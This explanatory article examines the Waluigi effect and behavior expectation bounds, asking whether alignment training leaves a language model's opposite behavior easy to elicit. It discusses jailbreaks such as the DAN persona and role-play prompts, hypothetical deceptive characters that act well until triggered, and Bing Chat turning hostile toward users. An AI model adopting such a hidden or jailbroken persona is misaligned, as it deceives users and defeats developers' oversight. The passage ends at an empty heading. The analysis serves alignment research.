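# Does alignment training leave the opposite behavior easy to reach? The Waluigi effect and behavior expectation bounds

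## How a trained model can still hold the behavior it was trained against

The Waluigi effect is the conjecture that training a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to behave well makes it easier to bring out exactly the opposite behavior. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Luigi has an evil counterpart, Waluigi (Byrnes 2023, *Waluigi Effect*). Cleo Nardo argued for the conjecture informally on the forum LessWrong in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023). A few weeks later, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues set out a mathematical framework called behavior expectation bounds (BEB) in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They prove that, under stated assumptions, a long enough prompt brings out a behavior that training has made rare but not removed.

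In both arguments, a language model is a weighted mixture of speakers, training changes the weights, and a prompt changes them again.

### Predicting text means guessing at the author

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the tokens so far. Formally, it is a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Developers train it on an enormous collection of text, adjusting its parameters to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in that text. The result, before any further training, is called a base model. To write with it, a program starts from a given text, called the prompt, then repeatedly draws a token from the model's distribution and adds it to the end.

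The training text comes from many people who disagree with one another, but a single document mostly has one author with one set of opinions, so its opening is evidence about the rest. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with a version of GPT-3 and a story about Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. Pat expected the two to fall at the same rate when the story described Pat as a physicist. But when the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model's continuation had Pat expecting the ball to land first, and then explained why that was wrong.

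To test the idea in a case with a known answer, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, equally likely to be of any type, and consists of ten propositions that author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the next item in 10,000 of these articles, without labels for author type. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 percent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 percent with a B-type author, and the remaining 36 percent only with an O-type author. A simple linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for A-type articles,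 the network produced A-type text 89 percent of the time.

That 98 percent is close to the best possible accuracy. Suppose the two sets of propositions are the same size and don't overlap, and authors pick from them at random. One time in sixteen, an O-type author will open with five propositions from the same set. Nobody could tell that opening from the work of an A-type or B-type author, so even a perfect reasoner who saw five propositions would name the type correctly only 97.9 percent of the time. Training on prediction alone therefore left the network with nearly all the information about the author that the text contained.

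Andreas describes a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One neuron's value predicted whether a film review was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy, and forcing that neuron to an extreme value set the tone of the reviews the network generated. But Andreas points out that real models track an author's state less reliably than the toy network does, since they can contradict themselves within a paragraph.

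### The mixture picture

The encyclopedia network's samples contradict one another, so the opinions in them belong to the authors it imitates rather than to the network. Simulator theory, which Nardo's post adopts, applies the same distinction to large models. The model simulates the many processes that put text on the internet, and the speakers in its output are simulacra, or *characters*, meaning consistent patterns of speaker that the model can continue. Nardo describes the output before any prompt as a "superposition" of all these characters, with weights that depend on the training data, the architecture and the training method. A prompt then updates the weights in a "roughly-bayesian" way.

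Nardo's running example is a chatbot whose prompt has it say that it hates croissants. The prompt fits both a character who hates croissants, which Nardo calls a luigi, and one who secretly loves them, which he calls a waluigi. More generally, the intended character is the well-behaved one that training or a prompt aims at. The opposite character has the same traits with their values reversed, and may hide this behind good behavior. Nardo gives three reasons why specifying the intended character might also help to specify its opposite. One of them uses Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how much description an object needs by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

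Wolf and colleagues, who cite both Andreas and Nardo for the idea, reduce the mixture to two components:

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

Here s is a stretch of text, and P(s) is the probability the model assigns to it. P₋ is the distribution of an ill-behaved component, and P₊ is the distribution of a well-behaved one. The prior weight α is the share of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. Wolf and colleagues start from many components, such as one for each source of training text, and sort them into two groups. An ill-behaved component in BEB is therefore a pool of bad text. It need not be a character with a personality, let alone a mirror image of the intended character, so Wolf and colleagues assume less than Nardo does in this respect.

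### How a prompt shifts the weights

The equation applies to whole texts, and this is what gives a prompt its leverage. If the model picked a component afresh for every sentence, earlier sentences would carry no information about which component comes next, and the ill-behaved one would keep its share α forever. Under the equation a single component accounts for the entire text, so every sentence bears on which one it is. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of the ill-behaved component after a prompt s:

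odds after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

The first factor is the prior odds. The second is the prompt's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the prompt is under the ill-behaved component than under the well-behaved one. The same rule applies to an opposite character and the intended one.

Suppose the prior odds of the opposite character are 1 to 1,000 and a prompt has two sentences, each 100 times likelier to come from the opposite character than from the intended one (for the second sentence, given the first). The first sentence raises the odds to 1 to 10, and the second raises them to 10 to 1. The opposite character's weight has then risen from about 0.1 percent to about 91 percent. A further sentence 100 times likelier to come from the intended character would return the odds to 1 to 10. A question about the capital of France, which fits either character equally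 well, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

It is often easier to work with the logarithms of these ratios, because they add where the ratios multiply. Natural logarithms are measured in nats. In the example, the opposite character starts 6.9 nats behind and gains 4.6 nats per sentence. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of one distribution from another is the average log-likelihood ratio of the first to the second, over samples from the first. The KL divergence of P₋ from P₊ is therefore the average number of nats per sentence by which text from the ill-behaved component, P₋, moves the odds toward that component. Swapping the two distributions generally gives a different number.

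How closely real models follow the rule is an empirical question. The theory also faces a conceptual difficulty, raised in the comments under Nardo's post. One can split the same distribution into characters in many ways, which threatens to leave the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 describe a model only relative to a particular split.

### What alignment training changes

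Alignment training is further training meant to make a base model helpful, honest and harmless. In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep training the model on next-token prediction, but now on chosen examples of good replies. In the mixture picture, this raises the weight of characters who would write such replies.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on the model's own output. People compare pairs of texts and pick the better one, developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and they then adjust the language model so that its output scores well. The usual recipe also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out what the penalty does. Without it, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring text,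 or on several if they tie. With a penalty of strength λ, the optimum is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / λ) / Z

where π₀(x) is the probability of text x before this training, r(x) is its reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. (Korbak and colleagues write β for λ; BEB uses β for something else.)

This has the same form as the reweighting rule, an old probability times a factor. The factor can be very small. If two replies start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 1 and λ is 0.1, the worse reply ends up about 22,000 times less likely than the better one. But the exponential of a finite number is never zero, so at this optimum the model can still produce anything it could produce before. RLHF with finite rewards and a KL penalty therefore does not aim to remove a behavior entirely. Korbak and colleagues describe a target that does, for a chatbot that must never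 curse. It multiplies the probability of every text that contains a curse by zero and leaves the others in proportion.

Actual training may not reach the optimum either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls the result "only suggestive" of practice, because developers can also keep a model near its starting point by stopping training early, and the formal equivalence probably fails in that case. The formula is a good reason to expect some of the earlier behavior to remain after RLHF, but it doesn't establish how much of any particular behavior remains after a real training run.

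### Two claims, and what would count as evidence

The *persistence claim* is that the unwanted behavior can still be brought out after alignment training. The stronger *sharpening claim* is that alignment training makes this behavior easier to bring out.

People confuse sharpening with persistence, partly because the name "Waluigi effect" covers both. Nardo defines the effect as sharpening, meaning that after a model is trained for a property, it is *easier* to elicit the opposite. Byrnes defines it as the fact that users can easily prompt a model to switch to the opposite personality. That is persistence, since it involves no comparison with an earlier state. Wolf and colleagues prove a version of persistence and leave sharpening by RLHF as an "open conjecture".

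One successful prompt establishes persistence for one model and one behavior, as long as the prompt does not simply dictate the bad text for the model to repeat. Failure to find such a prompt is weaker evidence against persistence, since nobody can try them all. To establish sharpening, someone has to measure the base model and the aligned model made from it in the same way, and find that the aligned one takes less prompting to behave badly. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its developer's rules, is not evidence of sharpening by itself, however short it is, because the base model might have done the same with less prompting. Wolf and colleagues remark that pretrained models take little effort to provoke into behaving badly.

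The comparison also depends on what "easy to reach" means. It can mean that a few sentences of prompt are enough to produce the behavior, that the behavior is likely in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to provoke it, or that further fine-tuning on a few examples brings it back. The reweighting rule for prompts does not cover the last case, because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters.

Training can make the opposite character rarer in ordinary use while also shortening the prompt needed to elicit it. In a hypothetical base model, the opposite character starts with odds of 1 to 10, and each sentence of an attack multiplies those odds by 5, so three sentences push them past 10 to 1. Suppose training cuts the starting odds to 1 to 1,000 but also makes the two characters more distinct, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by 100. Two sentences are now enough to reach 10 to 1, even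 though the opposite character's weight in ordinary use has fallen from 9 percent to a tenth of a percent. A large drop in bad behavior during normal use therefore does not refute the sharpening claim about prompts.

### February to April 2023

Much of the early discussion started with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which began reaching users in February 2023. On his blog, Willison describes a user asking Bing where the new Avatar film was showing. Bing answered that the film was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022, then confirmed that the date was 12 February 2023. Nardo later cited this conversation as a case of a chatbot that turned unfriendly and never became friendly again. GeekWire reported that the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had encountered a "split personality" in Bing and could not sleep afterward.

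Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post of 15 February, attributed the trouble to long sessions of 15 or more questions, in which users could provoke replies outside the tone the company had designed. According to Fortune (2023), the company was experimenting with a way for users to restart a conversation. In the mixture picture, a restart is a sensible remedy because it discards the accumulated evidence and returns every character to its prior weight.

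Bing Chat is weak evidence about alignment training. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a LessWrong post that collected examples of its behavior, expressed surprise at how bad the fine-tuning seemed. But a comment under that post proposed that Bing ran on a GPT-4 model without RLHF, and a later edit to the comment reports that this was confirmed. If so, Bing's behavior cannot show what RLHF does to a model.

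Nardo's post appeared on 3 March 2023. Using Bing as an example, it argued that RLHF would fail to eliminate deceptive opposite characters and might be making chatbots worse. The first version of the BEB paper followed in April. The paper's experiments on Meta's Llama 2 models come from a later version, because Meta did not release those models until July.

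## Three reasons why specifying a good character might specify its opposite

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo claims that training a desirable property into a model makes the "exact opposite" of that property easier to elicit. Later wording is sometimes more cautious. For example, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which sets out to formalize a mechanism for the effect, claims only that the opposite *can* become easier to elicit.

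Nardo's croissant example uses a prompt and no training. In the prompt, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one. Bob agrees that they are terrible and adds "Boo France." Alice then tells him that he loves bacon and eggs, and Bob replies that a full English is the only breakfast for a patriot. The user's question comes next, and the model answers it as Bob. Nardo treats prompting, fine-tuning and RLHF all as "optimisation pressure" that picks one character out of the many a model could continue, so what holds for a prompt should hold for training too. However, some of the arguments work for prompts but fail for training.

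Nardo offers three explanations, based on rules, character traits and plots, and regards them as one explanation put in three ways. But they support different conclusions.

### Rules and the people who break them

Nardo asks the reader to imagine the croissant dialogue on the first page of a novel. The novel might be a dystopia in which Bob hides his love of croissants from the breakfast police and eventually leads an uprising. Bob might also be sincere, as he could be in a romantic comedy or an advertisement. An experienced novel reader would keep both possibilities in mind, and a model trained on many novels should assign some probability to each.

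The inference also works outside fiction. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that users discuss pink elephants, and a law against motorbike gangs suggests that the country has some. Nardo claims that a model learns this association between rules and violations and extends it to rules that never appeared in its training text.

It is reasonable to associate a rule with the behavior it forbids. Suppose 50 of 1,000 forums have trouble with pink elephants, and 25 of those 50 post a rule about it, while only 5 of the other 950 do. A random forum has a 5 percent chance of trouble, but among the 30 forums with the rule the figure is 83 percent. This holds even if the rule halves the number of offending posts, because troubled forums are more likely to adopt it.

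So a rule in a prompt can make its own violation more likely than it would have been without the rule, which is sharpening, at least for prompts. The strength of the effect depends on the wording. Bob seems coerced largely because Alice tells him what he likes and dislikes, which people seldom do to each other. If he had ordered eggs and mentioned that he never liked croissants, few readers would expect him to rebel.

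Nardo makes a related point about flattering a character in the prompt. Describing her as smart and honest normally gets better answers from a model, but saying she has an IQ of 9000 should get worse ones, because characters with an IQ of 9000 appear in bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes. Adding that the story is definitely true doesn't help, since a narrator of fiction could write that too. The post gives no measurements to support these claims, as one commenter complained.

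Unlike a bare rule, alignment training includes examples of what happens after the rule. Suppose developers add 1,000 forums that post the rule and have no trouble. Trouble now occurs in 25 of the 1,030 forums with the rule (2.4 percent) and 25 of the 970 without it (2.6 percent), so the rule is no longer a warning sign. But the 25 troubled forums are still in the data, and a prompt that resembles them closely enough could still lead the model to write as their users did.

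A commenter under Nardo's post describes the same thing in terms of genre. In the commenter's account, RLHF in effect adds a genre to the training text, conversations between a user and a language model, in which refusals are common and secret villains don't occur. A jailbreak succeeds when the text looks more like fiction than like these conversations. Another commenter reported, without numbers, that opening a prompt as a real forum thread produced fewer opposite characters. Nardo accepted the point but replied that a user can also write in the style of fiction, so the forum opening doesn't protect against someone who wants the opposite character.

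The association between rules and violations is therefore a good argument that the opposite behavior persists after training. It would support the claim that training sharpens that behavior only if the model learned from its examples that rules exist but not that the assistant keeps them. That could happen for rules the examples don't cover, but Nardo doesn't show that it does.

### Traits take many bits and signs take few

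The explanation from traits is the most mathematical of the three. Nardo pictures a character as a list of traits, each with a number for its strength and direction. ChatGPT's list might begin with polite +0.8, politically liberal +0.4, racist −0.7, smart +0.3 and deceitful −0.2. A program that had to define politeness from scratch would be very long, whereas a plus or minus sign takes one bit. Nearly all of a character's Kolmogorov complexity, written K, therefore lies in the traits. Once training has located the good character, a program for the opposite one can reuse all those definitions and change only the signs:

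K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi)

The left side is the length of the shortest program that outputs the opposite character when it receives the intended one as input.

Specifying the opposite behavior can take very little extra code. A chess program that always plays the move it rates highest will play to lose if a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the ratings. But the program's opponent can't make that edit, and a user who only writes prompts can't make a similar edit to a language model. Whether some prompt would have the same effect depends on how the model responds to text, which program length doesn't measure.

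The argument also applies in reverse. Once the opposite character is specified, specifying the intended one takes only a few sign changes, so by this argument a model trained to play a villain should be just as easy to turn into a saint. If real models flip more readily toward bad behavior, something else must explain the difference.

Nardo concedes that Kolmogorov complexity is probably the wrong measure for what happens inside a model and replaces it with "semiotic complexity". This is S(c) = −log₂ P(c), where P(c) is the probability that the model itself gives to character c. A character with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a semiotic complexity of 10 bits. (A bit is the base-2 counterpart of a nat, and equals about 0.69 nats.)

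This is a better measure, but the argument doesn't survive the replacement intact. A short program can turn one character into another without making the second one probable. It is also no longer obvious what "given the luigi" means. If it means that the speaker definitely is the intended character, the opposite has probability zero. It must mean something like "given text that fits the intended character", and then Bayes' rule says how the complexity changes after a text t:

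S(c | t) = S(c) − log₂ [P(t | c) / P(t)]

P(t | c) is the probability of the text if c is the speaker, and P(t) is its average probability over all speakers. The text makes the opposite character easier to specify only if that character is likelier than the average speaker to produce it. This depends on the text, so it doesn't follow from the fact that a minus sign is easy to specify.

In the comments, Nardo argues that the two kinds of complexity should agree up to a constant, because stories can describe any computation, and thinks the constant is unlikely to undermine the explanation. But the explanation relies on a difference of a few bits. A constant of only 10 bits, a factor of 1,024 in probability, is enough to outweigh that difference.

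### The same argument with numbers

Imagine a model whose characters each have three traits, drawn independently from a list of 1,024, each with a good or bad sign. Every combination is equally likely. Picking a trait takes 10 bits and its sign takes 1, so specifying a character takes 33 bits. The intended character is honest, polite and law-abiding. Its open opposite is dishonest, rude and lawless, and behaves that way. There is also a hidden opposite, which has the same bad values but behaves exactly like the intended character until something gives it a reason to stop. Suppose it is 128 times rarer than the intended character, so specifying it takes 7 more bits.

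Now some text arrives. It begins with a passage from which it is clear that honesty, manners and respect for the law are going to matter, but not in which direction. After that come good replies. For each of the three traits, a good reply is twice as likely from a speaker with the good sign as from an open speaker with the bad one. The cost of each character, rounded to whole bits, is then:

| Character | Before any text | Traits known, signs unknown | After 10 good replies | After 100 good replies |
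|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 33 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Open opposite | 33 | 3 | 30 | 300 |
| Hidden opposite | 40 | 10 | 7 | 7 |

Learning which traits matter makes the open opposite 30 bits easier to reach, exactly as it does for the intended character. Nardo's argument is right about this. But the gain stops at 30 bits, because the traits are then known, while every good reply makes the open opposite another 3 bits harder to reach. After 11 replies it is as hard to reach as it was at the start, and further training makes it steadily harder.

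Good replies don't lower the odds of the hidden opposite, because it would have written the same ones. Its odds against the intended character start at 1 to 128 and stay there. This holds only if the imitation is perfect, because if the hidden opposite would slip even occasionally, each good reply lowers its odds.

The table also shows sharpening if one counts only the hidden opposite, but not if one counts all bad characters together. The hidden opposite has gone from 40 bits to 7, which makes it more than eight billion times as likely as it was before any text. But before any text, seven out of eight characters had a bad sign somewhere, and after 100 good replies the bad characters together have a share of less than 1 percent.

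A commenter under Nardo's post objected that signs can be relatively complex to specify too, because complexity depends on the coding scheme, and a user's coding scheme is tokens. By the commenter's count, a prompt can specify Picard, the *Star Trek* captain, in two tokens, plus two more to say that a conversation follows. An evil version takes one extra token, which is a third or a fifth of the total, depending on whether one counts the tokens for the conversation. The traits take so few tokens because the model already learned who Picard is during pretraining. Most of the saving that Nardo attributes to alignment training may come from pretraining instead.

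It is also unclear which character is the "exact opposite". Flipping all five signs on Nardo's list for ChatGPT gives a speaker who is rude, conservative, racist, somewhat stupid and somewhat deceitful, which is not the character people worry about. There are 31 ways to flip at least one of the five signs, all equally close in Nardo's sense. Nardo calls the jailbreak persona DAN ("Do Anything Now") the perfect waluigi to ChatGPT. But one commenter pointed out that DAN was still friendly and informative. It was ChatGPT with less filtering, so one trait had flipped and most of the others had stayed.

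### Heroes, villains and plot twists

The explanation from plots draws on structuralist narratology, the study of patterns that recur across stories. In one of the most common patterns, the protagonist has an antagonist with the opposite traits. Nardo's example is *101 Dalmatians*, in which Roger and Anita love dogs, are compassionate, enjoy simple pleasures and want a family, while Cruella de Vil hates dogs, is cruel, wants money and fur, and has no children. Readers wouldn't expect Cruella in a random text, but would naturally expect her after meeting Roger and Anita. A model that has learned how stories go should make the same prediction.

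This is a convincing account of stories, but Cruella is a different person from Roger and Anita, who stay kind throughout the film. The pattern predicts a second character with opposite traits, and a chatbot normally speaks for only one character. It may well explain why a model writing a story about a saintly assistant readily adds a villain. Explaining why the assistant itself would turn bad requires a plot in which the same character changes sides or drops a disguise.

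Such plots exist, and Byrnes lists one of them, "Evil All Along", among the causes of the effect. A commenter under Nardo's post gives a gentler example, the children's book *Green Eggs and Ham*, whose main character keeps refusing a dish and ends up loving it. When a story stresses how much a character hates something, a change of heart becomes more likely. This pattern doesn't require a villain or a lie, and it fits the croissant dialogue better than the Cruella example does.

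Plots could also explain why a model would turn bad more easily than good, which the argument about signs does not. If fiction has more villains who pretend to be good than heroes who pretend to be bad, then a model trained on it should be more likely to switch from good behavior to bad than the reverse. Several commenters wanted to use the reverse switch, by training a chatbot to be evil and then triggering its redemption. One skeptic asked for three stories that begin with only a villain, who becomes good by the end, and replies named *Megamind*, Gru from *Despicable Me* and several more.

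Such stories are rare, but Nardo had a better answer, which is that a good character who pretends to be bad is still deceptive and manipulative, and will still hand out the information that the developers wanted to withhold. Someone who pretends to be harmful usually has to do some harm to be believed, while a person can pretend to be harmless for years without doing any.

None of this measures how often apparently good speakers turn out to be bad in the text a model learns from, and the rate surely differs between thrillers and technical support forums. Some commenters asked whether developers should simply remove the fiction. One person replied that real life contains deceit too, and another worried that a model with no notion of deceit would be easy for a malicious user to manipulate. Researchers have since tested changes to pretraining text, which is a more direct way to find out how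 much the stories matter.

The plots are in the base model before alignment training starts, and nothing in that training deletes them, so they support persistence. They support sharpening only if the trained assistant reads like a hero in the opening chapter of a story, more so than whatever speaker the base model would have produced. That is possible for a chatbot that keeps announcing how harmless it is. It is less plausible for one that just fixes a spreadsheet formula. (Nardo also conjectures that a turn becomes close to inevitable if the conversation goes on long enough, which is a separate claim.)

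### What a base model can already do

Before alignment training, a base model has already learned from many villains, liars and rude strangers, so there is little room for sharpening on common traits. If a few words of prompt already get a rude speaker out of the base model, training it to be polite can save a user at most those few words. The user may also need extra words to overcome the training. Sharpening requires the training to save more words than it adds.

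In the example with three traits, a user of the base model needs only 11 bits of evidence to elicit a liar, 10 for the trait and 1 for the sign. A single word chosen from 2,048 equally likely ones carries that much information. After the training, the user needs 7 bits to make the hidden opposite as likely as the intended character, so lying has become slightly easier to elicit. But the 7 was an arbitrary choice. If hidden opposites are a million times rarer than sincere characters, the user needs about 20 bits, and training has made lying harder to elicit. It would still have made the full opposite, with all three traits reversed, easier to elicit, because that character takes 33 bits from scratch.

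So the argument is strongest for elaborate characters that pretraining text doesn't contain. A chatbot that resents a particular company's rules is much easier to specify once that company has trained a chatbot to follow them. But developers mostly worry about what such a character would do, like insulting people or giving dangerous instructions, and a base model can do these things without playing a resentful chatbot.

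Commenters under Nardo's post offered other explanations for why the effect seems real. One thought Nardo had it backward. In this commenter's view, OpenAI's training made ChatGPT harder to turn nasty, and people found it remarkable when somebody succeeded because nastiness had become rare. Either explanation would account for a stream of jailbreaks on social media.

Another commenter suspected that what the post describes as the Waluigi effect is actually growing capability. A more capable model picks up on subtler instructions, so a strange prompt that would have produced nonsense from an older model may work on a newer one. ChatGPT could then be easier to steer into an odd role than an earlier base model for reasons unrelated to its alignment training.

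A reader more sympathetic to Nardo replied that a friendly model must learn to recognize unfriendly behavior in order to avoid it, so it seems intuitive that the model could also produce such behavior more easily. The skeptic granted that fine-tuning might improve the model's understanding of friendliness and unfriendliness, but doubted that this would make it more inclined to be unfriendly. Pretraining also takes far more training steps than fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly steers the model among concepts it already has.

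The distinction between understanding a behavior and being inclined toward it seems right. A spam filter can be excellent at recognizing spam and never write any. But a chatbot uses the same network to recognize unfriendliness and to produce text, so better knowledge of what counts as unfriendly could make it more skillfully unfriendly once a prompt has brought that behavior out. That would make the opposite character worse, but no easier to reach.

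The same skeptic proposed that Nardo register predictions in advance and then test base and fine-tuned models blind. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats the effect as more settled. It calls the effect an "empirical phenomenon" and cites Nardo's post first among its sources, but the post does not measure how much prompting a base model and its aligned successor each need to show the opposite behavior.

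## Whether a long conversation drifts toward the opposite character

Nardo suspects that an opposite character emerges by itself if a conversation goes on long enough, without anyone coaxing it out. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* tentatively conjectures that opposite characters are "attractor states" of a language model, meaning states it tends to fall into and then doesn't leave. A later post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, names this the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture" and separates it from the Waluigi effect itself. The conjecture is about what happens within one conversation, while the effect is about a model before and after training, so either could be true without the other.

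### Why one bad line might outweigh many good ones

In the croissant example, a Bob who only pretends to hate croissants can say anything a sincere croissant-hater would say, so no such statement rules out the pretender. But a sincere Bob would never declare a love of croissants, so a single declaration rules him out. Because the pretender has some weight in the mixture, the model has some chance of writing that declaration at every step. Nardo concludes that the model will eventually write it, permanently ruling out the sincere Bob.

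Nardo links this to the asymmetry of KL divergence but doesn't work out the connection. Suppose the intended character writes only good lines and the hidden opposite writes a bad one 1 time in 100. The intended character is only slightly more likely to write a good line than the opposite is, so each good line gives about 0.01 nats of evidence for the intended character. A single bad line gives infinite evidence for the opposite, because the intended character never writes one. The KL divergence of the intended character from the opposite is therefore about 0.01 nats per line, and the divergence in the other direction is infinite.

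The divergence is infinite only if the intended character never writes a bad line. If it writes one in a million, a bad line gives only 9.2 nats of evidence for the opposite character, and the two divergences become 0.01 and 0.08 nats per line. They are still unequal, but enough good lines can now outweigh a bad one.

The argument also has a gap, because the divergence measures how quickly the opposite character's own text would reveal it, not how likely that character is to be writing.

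### The character who always says A

A commenter under Nardo's post objected that a chance of turning at every step doesn't make an eventual turn certain, because each good line makes a later turn a little less likely. In another commenter's example, the intended character always outputs A, the opposite character outputs A or B with equal chance, and the two start out equally likely.

The intended character is twice as likely as the opposite to produce an A, so each A halves the odds of the opposite. After n A's in a row, those odds are 1 to 2ⁿ, so the opposite's probability is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), and the next output is a B with half that probability. The intended character never produces a B, and the opposite produces no B in n outputs with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the chance of at least one B in n outputs is ½ × (1 − 1/2ⁿ).

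| Outputs so far, all A | Probability of the opposite | Chance that the next output is B | Chance, at the start, of a B within this many outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 25% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/66 | 48.4% |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 1/2,050 | 49.95% |

The last column never passes 50 percent, however long the conversation. If a model follows Bayes' rule exactly, drawing one output at a time and updating after each gives the same probabilities as picking a character at the start and letting it write everything. Half the time, that character is the intended one, which never outputs B.

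Nardo is right that a B moves the odds much further than an A does, but A's are more common, and the two effects cancel on average. The opposite character's probability starts at ½. The first output is an A three times in four, which lowers that probability to ⅓, and a B one time in four, which raises it to 1. The average is ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = ½, the same as the starting probability.

So the chance that such a model turns bad by itself can't exceed the opposite character's prior weight. If training has cut the odds of the opposite character to 1 to 1,000, at most one conversation in 1,001 will turn bad, however long the conversations run. This limit applies only to text the model samples from its own distribution. A user's messages can shift the odds as far as the user likes, and the BEB theorem is about those messages.

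Nardo replied that the commenters were probably right about the math, but that opposites who say B half the time wouldn't have survived pretraining and RLHF. In Nardo's view, the survivors are deceptive from the start, and each has its own trigger phrase. Good lines are no evidence against such a character. But the limit still holds, since the model can't reveal an opposite that wasn't there. If the trigger has to come from the user, a long conversation matters only because it gives the user more chances to stumble on it, which isn't drift.

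It is uncertain how much evidence a good line gives in real text. One commenter argued that authors who plan a twist usually leave clues, so a line without clues should count against the twist. Another commenter thought that new evidence of sincerity would get harder to find as the conversation went on, so the good character's probability might level off at, say, 80 percent.

### What a limited memory changes

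A real model reads only a limited number of tokens, its context window, and anything older has no effect on the next token, so it doesn't follow Bayes' rule over an unlimited conversation. In a follow-up post, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo describes GPT-3 as a finite-state Markov chain, a process with finitely many states whose next state depends only on the current one. The state is the text in the window.

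Several commenters thought the conjecture still held because the context window is limited. Suppose the window holds ten outputs. It can never contain more than ten A's, so the opposite's probability never falls below 1/1,025, and a B comes about once in 2,050 outputs. The chance of getting through another 10,000 outputs without one is less than 1 percent. The commenter who worked this out also assumed that a revealed opposite has no reason to go on pretending and says B forever. The window then always contains a B, so the intended character's probability stays at zero.

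That last assumption matters a great deal. If the opposite character keeps choosing between A and B at random, it will eventually produce ten A's in a row, and the last B will drop out of the window. This takes 2,046 outputs on average, the same as waiting for ten heads in a row from a fair coin. The probability of the opposite character then returns to 1/1,025, and the model behaves well for another 2,050 outputs or so. With this limited memory, the model therefore spends about half its time as each character.

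Lengthening the window from ten outputs to 20 increases the wait for a B from 2,050 outputs to about 2.1 million. The argument is stronger if the opposite character slips less often. If it slips once in 1,000 lines and the window holds 1,000 lines, a model that started with even odds between the two characters would slip about once in 3,700 lines. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000 for the opposite character, the model would slip once in 2.7 million lines. Training that lowers the opposite character's prior weight therefore also protects a model with a limited window, but it only delays the turn to that character.

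Nardo agreed that a limited context window favors characters who can prove themselves in a short text, and therefore favors the opposite character, but conceded that transitions to it "aren't inevitable", because a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word endlessly. If repetition starts once in 1,000 outputs and a B appears once in 2,050, about two thirds of conversations will end in repetition. The model is also only approximately stuck, since a language model gives every token some probability and so can always escape.

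One commenter recalled that opposite characters seemed to appear sooner than GPT-3's context window could explain. Another had never seen this happen and suspected that people had selected the examples where it happened quickly.

### Characters who turn back, and Bing Chat

Whether a bad line permanently rules out the good character depends on what usually follows such lines in the training text. A commenter objected that good characters do pretend to be bad, and gave Captain Renault from *Casablanca* as an example. Nardo accepted that some intended characters remain possible after a bad line, because they could be double or even triple agents, but guessed that their combined probability was small.

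Another commenter put the probability of the opposite character at 95 percent after a bad line. While the good opening is still in the context window, returning to the good character would require a story in which someone goes from good to bad to good, which is rare. Once the opening has dropped out of the window, the story only has to go from bad to good, which is more common. These figures are guesses about fiction, and a chatbot's training can change them. Training on conversations in which the assistant gives a bad reply and then corrects itself can teach the model that a bad reply is usually temporary.

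Nardo's evidence from actual chatbots is a collection of Bing Chat transcripts, in which Nardo never saw a rude Bing turn polite again. This fits the conjecture, but people collected the transcripts because Bing behaved badly in them. Someone who got an insult, changed the subject and received a normal search result had little reason to post the conversation. In the Avatar conversation that Nardo cites, the user wasn't trying to bring back the helpful assistant. One reader reported that Bing sometimes returned to stock replies and needed more coaxing to misbehave again.

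A small test on ChatGPT also went against the conjecture. A commenter used a role-play prompt based on Nardo's and got one forbidden answer, which ended with a warning that the act was illegal. When the commenter continued the story and asked for something else forbidden, ChatGPT refused. Nardo said ChatGPT refused because the second prompt was unconvincing as fiction. The refusal could also be the opposite character pretending to be good again, but if good behavior counts as pretense, no conversation could show a return to the good character.

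Forgetting and provocation are simpler explanations of Bing's behavior. *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish*, a blog post about Bing, attributes such changes to forgetting, which sets in as a conversation approaches the size of the context window. The post also quotes what Bing told the writer Ben Thompson after he antagonized it: that he was not a good person and that it would block, report and forget him. Both explanations fit Microsoft's observation that long sessions caused the trouble. Repeating the instructions should help if the model has lost them, but not if the good character has permanently disappeared, as in Nardo's account.

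Nobody outside the companies could check these explanations against Bing's training, which may not have included RLHF at all. The transcripts show that a deployed chatbot could turn hostile and stay that way for a while, but not how often it recovered.

### Measurements of long conversations

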